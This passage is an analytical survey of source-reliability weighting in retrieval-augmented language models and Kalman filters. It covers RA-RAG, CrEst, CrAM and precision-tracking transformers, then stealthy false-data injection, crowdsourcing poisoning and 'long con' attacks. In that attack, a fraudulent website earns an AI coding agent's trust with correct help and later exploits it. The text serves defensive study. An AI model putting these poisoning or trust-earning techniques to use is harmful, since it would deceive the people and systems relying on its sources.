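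A language model sometimes ignores the documents it is given and answers from memory, which would give a source credit for things its documents don't contain. RA-RAG therefore uses another model to check whether each answer follows from the source's documents, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". When Hwang and colleagues supplied only irrelevant documents for trivia questions, the model still answered 26% of the questions correctly, and the check reduced this to 4%.

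Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and continues in order of reliability until four have returned an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question from about 627,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 5,400, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources whether or not they covered the question gave an accuracy of only 68.9%.

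The researchers built artificial sources from three standard sets of questions. For each question, a language model paraphrased true documents and wrote false ones supporting nine different wrong answers. Each source covered about 60% of the questions. In the harshest test, each of nine sources was truthful either 90% or 10% of the time. The system set its weights using 200 questions and answered 1,400 others. The table shows its accuracy with the model Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

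| Number of mostly false sources | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| Unweighted vote | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Vote weighted by true reliability | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

With one bad source, RA-RAG's whole improvement over ordinary retrieval came from separating the sources and taking a vote across them. Weighting the votes mattered when bad sources were common, and it added 23 percentage points when there were seven. RA-RAG also did nearly as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. The results were similar when reliability varied continuously around an average of 0.6.

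Agreement could identify two good sources among nine because each false source picked its wrong answers at random. If all nine sources answer a question, the true answer gets 2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 2.5 votes on average, and each of the nine wrong answers gets about 0.7. Hwang and colleagues call the false sources adversaries, but real adversaries could agree on one wrong answer, which would then get about 6.3 votes and make the adversaries look like the reliable sources.

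The researchers also estimated the reliability of real people by checking their claims against Google News. The system estimated one politician's accuracy at 17.5% and another's at 53.9%, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated 16.5% and 60.6% of the same claims true. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the estimate was 66.0% and the researchers' own check gave 73.8%. These estimates are good, but the news search may have found articles reporting the fact-checkers' verdicts. Few web pages get that much scrutiny, so Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle with specialized topics. They also point out that the weights stay fixed between updates, so a reliable account would keep its high weight for a while after being hacked.

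### Agreement between documents

RA-RAG relies on a source's record, which an unfamiliar web page doesn't have. The method that Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *CrEst* scores each document using only the other documents retrieved for the same question. It converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then assumes that there is an ideal true document, which nobody has seen, and defines

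credibility = 1 / (expected squared distance from the true document)

This is a precision in the same sense as in the Kalman filter, with distances between texts in place of errors in degrees.

The method can estimate these distances without finding the true document. If the documents' errors are independent, the expected squared distance between two documents is the sum of their expected squared errors. Three documents give three such sums, which is enough to solve for each error:

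squared error of A = ½(AB + AC − BC)

Here AB is the expected squared distance between documents A and B. Suppose AB is 2 and both AC and BC are 10. The squared errors of A and B are then each 1, and that of C is 9, so C gets a ninth of the credibility of A or B. If B is a copy of A, AB is 0, and the formula gives A a squared error of 0 and infinite credibility, although A is no more accurate than before.

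Adila and colleagues use the scores in two ways. One version labels each document in the prompt as low, medium or high credibility. It runs the language model several times, with scores from a different embedding model each time, and keeps the answer most similar to the others. The other version runs the language model once and multiplies its attention to each document by the document's average score.

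They tested both versions on three open-weight models and five sets of questions, using documents that earlier researchers had retrieved. On the four sets with short answers, the labels raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points over unweighted retrieval, and the attention scores raised it by 3.7. The effect of the labels ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 31, both with Gemma 7B. Some of the labels' advantage may come from choosing among several answers, since the label version improved with more embedding models and the attention version didn't.

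Most of the unreliable documents in these tests were ordinary search results that didn't contain the answer. In a further test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another word of the same kind in 20% to 80% of the documents that contained it. As this share grew, the scores separated corrupted documents from intact ones less well. Such changes are hard for the method to detect because replacing one name or departure time may barely move a document's embedding. The researchers also showed that documents with the right answer tend to score higher than documents without it, but a score that measured only relevance could produce the same pattern.

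CrEst can give high scores to false documents when they make up more than half of those retrieved. Adila and colleagues acknowledge this and name adversarial noise as one possible cause. They expect such cases to be rare, based on an analysis of search results from 2016, and did not test CrEst against an attacker who tries to create one.

### Attention scaled by a given score

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, leave the estimation of credibility to someone else and ask how a model should use the scores. Simply stating them in the prompt is unreliable, as the previous section showed. CrAM instead changes how much attention the model gives each document. It first rescales the scores:

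scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention weight of every token in a document by that document's scaled score and adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1.

This rescaling discards the absolute level of credibility. The lowest-scoring document always gets zero attention weight in the heads that CrAM modifies, and the highest-scoring one keeps its full weight. If two documents score 0.95 and 0.90, the second gets no attention in those heads. If they score 0.2 and 0.1, the first keeps its full weight, as if it were perfectly credible.

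CrAM modifies only some attention heads. To choose them, the researchers took 100 questions, each with a known false document, and measured how much blocking that document in each head reduced the probability of the false answer. With Llama3-8B, accuracy on Natural Questions was 36.9% when they modified only the selected heads and 22.4% when they modified all 1,024.

In the main test, each question came with four Wikipedia documents and one news-style false document written by GPT-3.5. The researchers used either ideal scores, 10 for each Wikipedia document and 1 for the false one, or scores that GPT-3.5 assigned. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

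| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four Wikipedia documents | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| With the false document, unweighted | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Ideal scores stated in the prompt | 29.9% | 53.5% |
| CrAM with ideal scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |
| Low-scoring documents removed, GPT-3.5 scores | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM with GPT-3.5 scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |

One false document among five made retrieval worse than no retrieval. CrAM reversed nearly all the damage, even with imperfect scores. Including the scores in the prompt helped this model a lot, but it reduced Llama2-13B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 28.0% to 23.1%.

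With ideal scores, CrAM did slightly better than the same model given only the Wikipedia documents. Deng and colleagues suspect that the false documents revealed the right answer by denying it, for example with the claim that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

The researchers also tested CrAM with up to three false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer, and it lost less accuracy than the other methods. Such documents are harder to handle than the scattered errors in the RA-RAG tests. But the ideal scores already identified the false documents, and nobody designed those documents to get a high score from GPT-3.5. The results therefore show that a model can make good use of a credibility score, but not whether the score would remain reliable if someone tried to raise it.

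### Precision inside the network

In each layer of a transformer, attention updates the network's representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by how well the tokens match. An ordinary transformer doesn't calculate how uncertain the result is. Three recent designs add this calculation, using the mathematics of the Kalman filter. *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2025) and *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) describe designs of the same names, and *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bayesian Filtering Transformer.

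| | Robust Filter Attention | Kalman Linear Attention | Bayesian Filtering Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | A hidden quantity that changes along the text | A running summary of the text so far | The representation of each token |
| Prediction error | Difference between the current token and what an earlier token predicts | Difference between a token's content and what the summary predicts | The output of attention, though it is not strictly a difference |
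| Source of the precision | Distance between the two tokens | Features of the new token | Spread of the values that attention mixes, and a learned starting value |
| Main improvement | Texts longer than those in training | Keeping track of a changing situation | Recommending rare items and learning from noisy data |

**Robust Filter Attention.** Each earlier token makes a prediction about the current one. The variance of that prediction depends on n, the number of tokens between them:

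variance = αe^(−2μn) + β

Each attention head learns its own values of α, β and μ. If α is negative, more distant tokens are less reliable, as one might expect. If it is positive, they are more reliable, and the head pays less attention to the immediate past. The attention weight is then roughly proportional to

precision × (1 + precision × error²/c)^(−k)

where c and k determine how quickly a large prediction error reduces the weight. This resembles the smooth weighting that protects a Kalman filter from a thermometer reading of 260 degrees.

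Racioppo trained small networks on 512-token passages from Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Lower is better. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 202 with a widely used method of encoding word positions and 37 with the version of Robust Filter Attention that did best on short passages. Removing the distance-based precision from that version raised perplexity to 63. But an older method that simply penalizes distance reached 26. Racioppo attributes the gap to double counting. The new method treats the predictions from earlier tokens as independent, so it overestimates the total precision as the text gets longer.

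According to the lay summary of *Robust Filter Attention*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the method can reduce "the influence of inconsistent or noisy inputs", meaning tokens that fit poorly with the current one. The main experiments test the method on longer passages rather than passages containing false information.

**Kalman Linear Attention.** This design replaces attention to all earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size, which saves computation on long texts. The network computes a precision for each new token from the token's features and uses it to update the summary. In the simplest case, the precision of the summary changes as follows:

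new precision = λ/(1 + pλ) + Λ

Here λ is the old precision, p is the variance added between tokens and Λ is the precision of the new token. For the poor thermometer in the drifting room, λ is 1/3, p is 1 and Λ is 1/12. The first term is then 1/4 and the total is again 1/3, so the gain is again 0.25.

A Kalman filter normally has to process its readings one at a time, which is slow on the hardware used to train language models. Shaj and colleagues show that the precision updates can be grouped and computed in parallel. Their design tracks changing situations better than other parallel designs. In a test of following repeated rearrangements of five objects, it needed only one or two layers, while ordinary attention needed more layers as the sequence grew. Among the combinations they compared, replacing the last attention layer of a small language model with the new layer gave the best average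 score on eight tests of common sense. The researchers have not yet used the summary's precision to detect false statements or unfamiliar prompts.

In the Bayesian Filtering Transformer, each token's representation has its own precision, which changes from layer to layer. Attention gives more weight to tokens with high precision. The network then estimates the precision of attention's output from how much the combined values differ. It calculates the gain K as the Kalman filter does, from the precisions of the output and the old representation.

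The update differs from the filter's, though, because the network multiplies the attention output by K and adds it to the old representation without first subtracting the expected value. With an old estimate of 20, a reading of 26 and a gain of 0.25, this would give 26.5, whereas the filter would give 21.5. A network can learn to make its attention output behave like a correction, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Racioppo's design makes the same simplification, and Racioppo notes that the filter would add only the correction.

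Repetition also raises a precision estimate based on the spread of values. If attention is divided equally among n tokens with identical values, the formula by Long and colleagues gives a precision proportional to n + 1. Ten such tokens produce 5.5 times the precision of one, whether they come from ten witnesses or from ten copies of one witness's statement. The effect would probably be smaller with real copies, because each appears in a different context and would have somewhat different values.

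Long and colleagues first tested the design on recommendations, where the tokens are products or films that a person has chosen. In 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, the design significantly increased how often the right item appeared in the top ten. For sports products, this rate rose by 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4% for the most popular, which supports the idea that tracking uncertainty helps most when data are scarce.

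They then trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters to answer questions. When they corrupted up to 40% of the answer tokens in the training data, the new design scored 3.9% higher on average than ordinary training. When each question came with one useful passage and 4 to 19 distracting ones, it scored 7.8% higher. These are relative gains in a score that measures overlap with the right answer. The design also scored 8.3% higher when the answer tokens were clean, so not all of its advantage comes from handling noise. The distracting passages were real search results, not falsehoods written to mislead the model.

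### Precision without provenance

None of the three network papers describes a test against an adversary in its main experiments. More importantly, the precision in these networks does not measure how reliable a source is. Suppose the travel assistant reads that a flight leaves at 7:00, once in the output of the airline's database and once on an anonymous web page. Robust Filter Attention computes the precision of each passage from its distance to the current token, so moving the web page closer could change its precision, but having a different author for the same text could not. The method's other weighting factor measures how well the passage fits the current token, and a false departure time can fit perfectly well.

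In the other two designs, precision depends on the content of the text. If a passage begins with the airline's name, later layers could learn to treat the passage differently, but an anonymous page can include the name too. A Kalman filter gets R from tests of the thermometer, whereas these networks compute precision partly from the words whose reliability is in question, so whoever writes the words can influence the precision.

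Training doesn't supply the missing information either, because it rewards accurate prediction of the training data. A widely repeated myth may be easier to predict than a correction that appears only once.

The Bayesian Filtering Transformer could take in outside information through the starting precision of each token, which includes a number that the developer can set. For recommendations, Long and colleagues based this number on how often people had chosen an item. For language models, they set it to 1 for every token because they had no comparable measure of reliability. A system that tracks provenance could use a different value for the airline's database than for an anonymous page. In the attention step, this precision has the same effect as the scaled scores in CrAM, since both multiply the attention weights, which are then rescaled to add up to 1.

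## When an attacker falsifies what a trusted source says

Suppose a developer gives the airline's database a higher precision than an anonymous web page, and both values are correct when nobody has tampered with the reports. If someone then alters the database's output, the travel assistant will give the false departure times the same high weight as true ones. Control engineers have studied this problem for the Kalman filter since at least 2010, because vehicles, power grids and chemical plants rely on sensors whose signals an intruder could change in transit. In most of this work, they assume the filter's weights stay fixed and the attacker knows them.

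### The most accurate sensor is the best target

In *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation*, Lu and Niu (2017) asked how an attacker should divide false noise of a fixed total variance among several sensors that measure the same quantity. The filter first combines their readings into one, giving each sensor a weight c equal to its share of the total precision. If the attacker adds independent noise with variance B to a sensor, the variance of the combined reading grows by c²B. The attacker therefore does the most damage by putting all the noise on the sensor with the largest c, the one with the smallest noise variance.

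If three sensors have noise variances of 1, 4 and 4, their precisions are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so their weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A bias of 3 in the first sensor moves the combined reading by 2, while the same bias in either of the others moves it by 0.5. The attack on the first sensor therefore adds sixteen times as much squared error.

The best strategy changes if the attacker can coordinate the false signals so that they rise and fall together. They then add up instead of partly cancelling, and Lu and Niu prove that the attacker should spread them over all the sensors, with standard deviations in proportion to the weights. For a total false variance of 9, the results are:

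| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Variance added to the combined reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, split evenly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Independent, best for the attacker | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Coordinated, best for the attacker | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Coordinating the noise across sensors adds little here because one sensor gets most of the weight. Coordination matters much more when the sources are equally trusted. With ten equally accurate sensors, coordinated noise adds ten times as much variance to the estimate as independent noise with the same total variance.

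A filter that expects an attack may do better if it sometimes leaves out its best sensor. In *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (Lu and Niu, 2015), a filter chose which of three sensors to use while an attacker chose which to falsify. The sensors' noise had standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5, and error was the sum of the expected squared errors in an object's position and speed. If the filter always used all three sensors, an attacker who added independent noise to the most accurate one caused an error of 10.2, compared with 3.9 for the least accurate. The filter's best strategy was to use all three 60% of the time and only the two less accurate ones otherwise, which lowered the worst average error the attacker could cause to about 8.1. But the game assumes that an attack is certain and that the filter never tests for one, so it overstates the case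 for leaving out a good sensor.

### One false reading fades, but a constant bias stays

The gain for the poor thermometer in the drifting room stays at 0.25, so if someone raises a single reading by b degrees, the estimate rises by 0.25b. Each unaltered reading after that removes a quarter of the remaining shift, which falls to 0.19b, then 0.14b, and is about 0.01b after ten readings. Niu and Huie (2012), in *System State Estimation in the Presence of False Information Injection*, found the same pattern in a filter that tracks a moving object. In their simulations, the filter returned to its normal accuracy within two to seven steps, even when the false signal had a thousand times the variance of the sensor's noise.

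If the attacker instead raises every reading by b, the shift after n readings is

shift = b(1 − (1 − K)ⁿ)

With a gain of 0.25, the estimate's error is 25% of b after one reading, 44% after two, 58% after three and 68% after four. The error eventually reaches b, because the filter has no other information about the room. A gain of 0.05 leads to the same final error, but takes about 22 readings instead of four to get 68% of the way there.

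A second, honest thermometer limits the shift. The estimate settles at the point where the two pulls balance:

K₁(b − shift) = K₂ × shift

so the shift is b multiplied by K₁/(K₁ + K₂), the false thermometer's share of the total gain. Suppose b is 6 degrees. If the poor thermometer is false and the good one honest, the false one has a tenth of the total gain, and the estimate ends up 0.6 degrees too high. If the good thermometer is the false one, the estimate ends up 5.4 degrees too high.

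A low weight therefore slows a persistent source's effect on the estimate but doesn't stop it. Only a source that disagrees can stop it, and how well it does so depends on its own weight. In the second case, the prediction errors also make the honest thermometer look faulty, because its readings average 5.4 degrees below the estimate while the false one's average 0.6 degrees above it.

### The chi-square test and how attacks pass it

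Operators usually look for false sensors with the same comparison that gating uses to discard single readings. For one sensor, the test computes

g = (y − x)² / (P + R)

If the noise is Gaussian and nobody has tampered with the sensor, g follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The operator chooses a threshold and investigates when g exceeds it. A threshold of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, and without tampering, g exceeds it in 0.27% of readings.

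A stealthy attack is a falsification kept small or regular enough to pass this test. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) points out that noise helps hide such attacks because an operator may mistake them for more noise.

Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that for any increase in the alarm rate that an attacker is willing to risk, there is a largest shift in the prediction error that stays within it. The prediction errors of the poor thermometer have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so with a threshold of 9 the rates are:

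| Shift in the prediction error | Alarm rate per reading |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.27% |
| 2 degrees | 0.64% |
| 4 degrees | 2.3% |
| 8 degrees | 16% |
| 12 degrees | 50% |

A shift of 2 degrees hardly changes the alarm rate, but if it persists, it raises the estimate by another half a degree with every reading. After forty readings the estimate is 20 degrees too high, and the test has most likely raised no alarm.

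An operator who averaged the prediction errors over those forty readings would probably notice, because the average would be about 2 degrees, more than three times its expected standard deviation. But the attacker can use a smaller shift. Jovanov and Pajic's analysis also covers tests that add up squared errors over a window of readings, and a small enough shift can still pass such a test, whatever fixed length the window has. In the drifting room, even a tiny shift accumulates if it continues long enough.

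A more precise sensor leaves an attacker less room for false readings, but falsifying it can still move the estimate further. With P at 4, a shift of half a standard deviation is 2 degrees for the poor thermometer and about 1.2 for the good one. The filter multiplies the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.75, so the estimate moves by 0.5 degrees with the poor thermometer and about 0.9 with the good one.

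Some falsifications don't change the alarm rate. Suppose a room's temperature varies around 20 degrees, and an attacker reverses every deviation, so that a reading of 23 arrives as 17. Every prediction error then changes sign. Because the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, their distribution stays the same, and no statistical test of the readings can reveal the attack. According to *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018), this reversal causes the largest estimation error within a common class of attacks, which multiply the prediction errors and add noise without changing their distribution.

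### How much damage one sensor can do

The need to avoid detection does limit the attacker. Bai and Gupta, in *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor*, calculate the limit for a filter with a single sensor. The sensor measures a quantity that tends to return to its normal level. A fraction a of any deviation remains at the next step, and random disturbances add a variance of W. In the notation used here, and with a between 0 and 1, their bound is

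expected squared error ≤ [a²(K² + 2Kα)(1 + 2ε)(P + R) + W] / (1 − a²)

Here ε measures how much risk of detection the attacker accepts. The average squared prediction error can be at most 1 + 2ε times its normal value. The number α depends on what the attacker knows. The most damaging attack pushes the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so knowing the true value or the honest readings helps the attacker.

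In their numerical example, a is 0.4, W is 1 and R is 0.1. For an attacker who keeps the average squared prediction error at its normal value (ε = 0), their formulas give:

| Situation | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 1.01 |
| The filter ignores the sensor | 1.19 |
| The attacker sends readings from a simulated copy of the system | 1.37 |
| Bound for an attacker who can't see the honest readings | 1.60 |
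| The attacker reverses the sign of every reading | 1.72 |
| Bound for an attacker who sees the honest readings | 1.85 |
| Bound for an attacker who knows the true value | 1.87 |

All of these attacks make the filter less accurate than it would be with no sensor, but none doubles its normal error. An attacker who sees the honest readings and lets the average squared prediction error triple could raise the error to about 2.75.

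The bound assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the tests compare averages of the prediction errors with their expected values. Bai and Gupta point out that a different test could catch the most damaging attacks, because those attacks make successive prediction errors depend on each other. The simulated readings and the reversed signs would pass every statistical test.

In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) later removed the restriction on tests. They studied attacks on the commands sent to a machine rather than on its sensors. An attack is strictly stealthy, in their terms, if no test can detect it better than a random guess. They measure detectability by how far each prediction error's distribution is from what it would be without an attack, and by how much information each error gives about the next. A strictly stealthy attack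 must keep both at zero.

### When the error has no limit

The bound grows as a approaches 1, because the denominator 1 − a² approaches zero. At a = 1, deviations no longer die out, as in the drifting room. Bai and Gupta show that in this case an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large without being detected, even without knowing anything about the system's current state.

With several sensors, the result depends on which ones the attacker controls. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) found the exact condition under which an attacker can cause unlimited error without being detected. As Jovanov and Pajic restate it, there must be some kind of error that doesn't die out by itself, the attacker must control every sensor that would register it, and the false readings must be able to push the estimate toward that error. One of Mo and Sinopoli's published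 proofs was wrong, but they have since posted a correction and the result stands.

Suppose a car tracks its position using GPS and a speed sensor. If the filter's position estimate is 100 metres off, it will still be 100 metres off a minute later, as long as the estimate and the car move at the same speed. The speed sensor doesn't register this error, so an attacker who controls only the GPS signal can gradually increase it. A camera that recognises landmarks would prevent this. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) cites work on ground and aerial vehicles whose estimated paths drifted from their real ones before anyone detected the false signals.

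For the room, a second thermometer that the attacker hasn't tampered with is enough to expose the attack. As the estimate moves away from the true temperature, that thermometer's prediction errors grow and eventually trigger the alarm. The attack also does less damage if errors fade by themselves. Suppose a tenth of any deviation disappears between one reading and the next, and the attacker again adds half a degree to the estimate each time. The shift then levels off at 5 degrees, where the amount that fades equals the half degree added. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise finds that in vehicles, a constant shift in the prediction errors has a limited effect on quantities that return to normal and an unlimited effect on those that don't.

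Jovanov and Pajic show that occasional authentication can also restore a limit on how far an attacker can shift the estimate. A sensor can attach a cryptographic code to a message to prove that nobody altered it on the way. If the thermometer does this for every tenth reading, the attacker has to let that reading through unchanged, and an estimate that is 20 degrees too high will produce a prediction error of five standard deviations. The attacker therefore has to keep the total shift small at all times, even if they know which readings will carry a code. In three studies of car systems, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages kept control of the car satisfactory under attack. The code doesn't help if the sensor itself produces false readings.

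### What carries over to text

These results apply directly when an AI model reads a stream of numbers with a known noise variance, such as temperatures from a tool. Only some of them carry over to claims in documents.

An attacker also prefers trusted sources when the inputs are text, because a source's evidence weight increases with its accuracy r. But text has no natural counterpart to a fixed budget of noise. The attacker's main difficulty is getting control of a source, and an airline's database is presumably harder to alter than a blog. On a four-option question, two blogs with r = 0.7 that name the same wrong answer add 3.9 to its log-odds if the model treats them as independent, almost as much as the 4.0 from a database with r = 0.95. Coordination is therefore at least as important for text as for sensors, and it only requires agreeing on one wrong answer.

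Repetition can do more damage with claims than with measurements. A thermometer that always reads six degrees too high can't move the estimate by more than six degrees. Claims have no such limit if a model counts repetitions as new evidence, the mistake described earlier for copied documents. If a source with r = 0.6 repeats a yes-or-no claim twelve times, a belief of 1% rises to 57%. If an honest source contradicts the claim each time, the belief still moves towards certainty in the answer from the source with the higher weight, whereas a Kalman filter would settle on a compromise. Counting each source only once prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the harm from giving a false source too much weight. If the model starts at 50% and assigns 0.95 to the false source and 0.8 to the honest one, its belief in the false answer still rises to 83%.

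The chi-square test doesn't carry over to text, because it compares each error with a known distribution of normal errors. Even for chemical plants, Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, analyze only a linear approximation near the plant's steady state, because without it the distributions are usually not Gaussian and the problem is harder. When a web page lists a departure at 7:00 instead of 6:30, there is no variance to divide the error by. A model could estimate how improbable the claim is, but many false departure times are as plausible as the true one. An attacker who writes text therefore needs only a plausible falsehood and doesn't have to imitate noise. The models tested by Yang and colleagues accepted plausible falsehoods from a search tool more often than any other kind.

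Bai and Gupta's bound also requires a model of normal errors. The damage is limited because a large lie produces unusual prediction errors, but a false claim in a retrieved document can reverse a decision without looking unusual. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for documents without specifying how often honest ones make each kind of mistake.

Mo and Sinopoli's condition applies here as an analogy, not as a theorem. A false belief can persist undetected if the attacker controls every source that bears on it, however many honest sources the model reads about other things. If only the airport's website lists a flight's gate, accurate pages about the airline, the weather and the departure time can't reveal that the listed gate is wrong.

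## When an attacker manipulates the reliability estimate

The attacks in the previous section didn't change the filter's weights. But most systems don't know R or r in advance and have to estimate them from their sources' behavior, so an attacker can also manipulate the weights.

*SoK* (2025), a review of trust between AI agents, notes that one marketplace offers over 34,000 third-party tools. It concludes that fixed lists of approved sources are no longer enough and that systems must weight sources by a reputation that changes over time. This is sound advice for handling honest mistakes, but it is risky against an attacker, who can behave in ways meant to raise a source's reputation.

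### Earning trust by agreement

An adaptive Kalman filter estimates R by averaging the squared prediction errors and subtracting P. If an attacker makes the inaccurate thermometer report whatever the filter predicts, its readings carry no information about the room, but every prediction error is zero. With P = 4, the estimate of R is then −4. A variance can't be negative, so the filter needs a minimum value for R. If that minimum is 0.1, the gain rises from 0.25 to 4/4.1, or 0.98. A later reading that is 10 degrees too high then moves the temperature estimate by 9.8 degrees instead of 2.5.

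Recalculating P hardly helps. With R at 0.1, P in the drifting room falls to about 1.1, but the gain is still 0.92. The method of Bopardikar and colleagues can't produce a negative R, but an attacker can still manipulate it. If P settles between windows, an echoing thermometer lowers its R from 12 to 3 after the first window, then to 1.3, 0.75 and 0.5 after the next three.

Gating limits the damage. At P = 4 and R = 0.1, prediction errors should have a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, so a gate set at three standard deviations rejects the false reading that is off by 10 degrees. But it accepts one that is off by 6 degrees, which moves the estimate by 5.9 degrees. Before the thermometer had a track record, the gate would have accepted an error of up to 12 degrees, but that error would have moved the estimate by only 3 degrees.

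Truth discovery methods have the same weakness. They estimate the right answers and the reliability of the people who supply them at the same time, without an answer key. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes one called the Gaussian truth model. It estimates each right answer as a precision-weighted average of the workers' answers, as the Kalman filter does with its inputs. It then sets each worker's variance to roughly the average squared distance between that worker's answers and the estimates, and repeats both steps until the values converge. A worker who stays close to the consensus gets a low variance and a high weight.

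Fang and colleagues added fake workers to such systems. Their attack searches for the false values that shift the targeted answers furthest after the system has readjusted its weights, and it keeps every value within the range of the honest ones so that none looks like an outlier. In one test, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When 10% of the workers were malicious, each targeted text got one false rating. With a related method that also weights workers by their distance from the consensus, the average squared shift was 93.69, which is a typical shift of about 9.7 points. With equal weights, a shift that large would have required a false rating more than 100 points from the honest average, so the fake workers had probably received more than an equal share of the weight.

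An attacker can earn trust on yes-or-no questions whose results it can't change. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied the Dawid-Skene model, a standard method that estimates two accuracies for each worker, one for when the true answer is yes and one for when it is no. Workers who always contradict the majority soon lose their influence under this model. The researchers' fake workers instead agreed with the majority where they couldn't change the result and lied where the vote was close. The researchers chose these answers to maximize the number of changed results plus the fake workers' estimated accuracies.

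The attack's effect depended heavily on the data. When 27% of the workers were malicious, it changed nearly half the results in a set of 2,134 photographs that people had sorted into genuine and other smiles. When the malicious workers simply contradicted the majority every time, they changed few of them. Even with only two fake workers, who labeled 250 photographs each, the attack changed over a tenth of the results. But in a set of 1,000 tweets, it never changed more than about 2%. Each tweet had 20 honest labels and each photograph only about eight, which probably explains part of the difference. These figures count changes from the original results, some of which may already have been wrong.

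Miao and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker could see every honest label, and the attack weakened when the attacker saw fewer. Knowing how the system combines the labels matters less. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* presents an attack that doesn't require this knowledge, and in which the attacker also chooses which items to label.

### Being right until it matters

Checking sources against real outcomes would expose a thermometer that only echoes predictions, but not a source that is accurate whenever someone checks. An attacker who controls a flight-data service can leave it accurate for years and then change a single departure time.

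Let q be the compromise probability, the probability that someone who wants a particular false claim believed controls the source. An honest source is right with probability r. A compromised one asserts the attacker's claim whether or not it is true. For a yes-or-no claim, the source therefore asserts the claim with these probabilities:

if the claim is true: (1 − q)r + q

if the claim is false: (1 − q)(1 − r) + q

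Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by the ratio of the two:

((1 − q)r + q) / ((1 − q)(1 − r) + q)

The top can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't be less than q, so the ratio never exceeds 1/q. With r = 0.98 and q = 0.05, it is 14, whereas the formula that ignores q gives 49. The table shows how little a better record adds once r is high:

| Source accuracy r | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 |
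| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 100 | 20 |

If the model's prior belief in a claim is 0.1%, a source with q = 0.05 can't raise it above 2%, however good its record. The ceiling also holds with more than two possible answers. With ten, a source with r = 0.98 would multiply the odds by 441 if it were certainly honest, but by only 19 when q = 0.05.

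A good record raises the estimate of r, but it can't lower q if compromised sources do at least as well on checks as honest ones, and it raises q if they do better. Suppose honest sources are wrong 2% of the time and compromised ones are never wrong when checked. An honest source has a 13% chance of passing a hundred checks without an error, so a perfect record on those checks raises q from 0.05 to 0.28. An attacker can keep q at 0.05 by including a few ordinary mistakes.

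The ceiling applies only to the claim the attacker wants believed. If the source denies that claim, it can't be compromised, so the denial counts at the full factor of 49. q depends on the claim as well as the source, because some claims are more worth falsifying than others. Hardly anyone gains by falsifying the departure time of an ordinary flight, but many people would gain from a false bank account number for a refund.

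Experiments with AI agents show the same pattern. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested coding agents on 56 scenarios in which a fraudulent website first gave correct help and later tried to exploit them. As the number of correct answers increased from zero to five, the attack's success rate rose from 25.0% to 85.7% for Codex running GPT-5.5, and from 37.5% to 67.9% for ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash. Two other attacks also worked better after the site had helped, though their success rates stayed lower. The paper calls this trust-like behavior and doesn't claim that the agents trust the site as a person would. The help also gave the agents a longer history with the site, which may have had a separate effect.

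Freezing a source's reputation makes the problem worse. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes networks of AI agents that learn during a warm-up period how far to trust one another. When trust stayed fixed afterward, an attacker that had behaved well during the warm-up defeated the defense in every model tested. Occasional later updates restored much of the protection. But updates can correct for a lie only after someone notices it, so they do little against a source that needs to lie only once.

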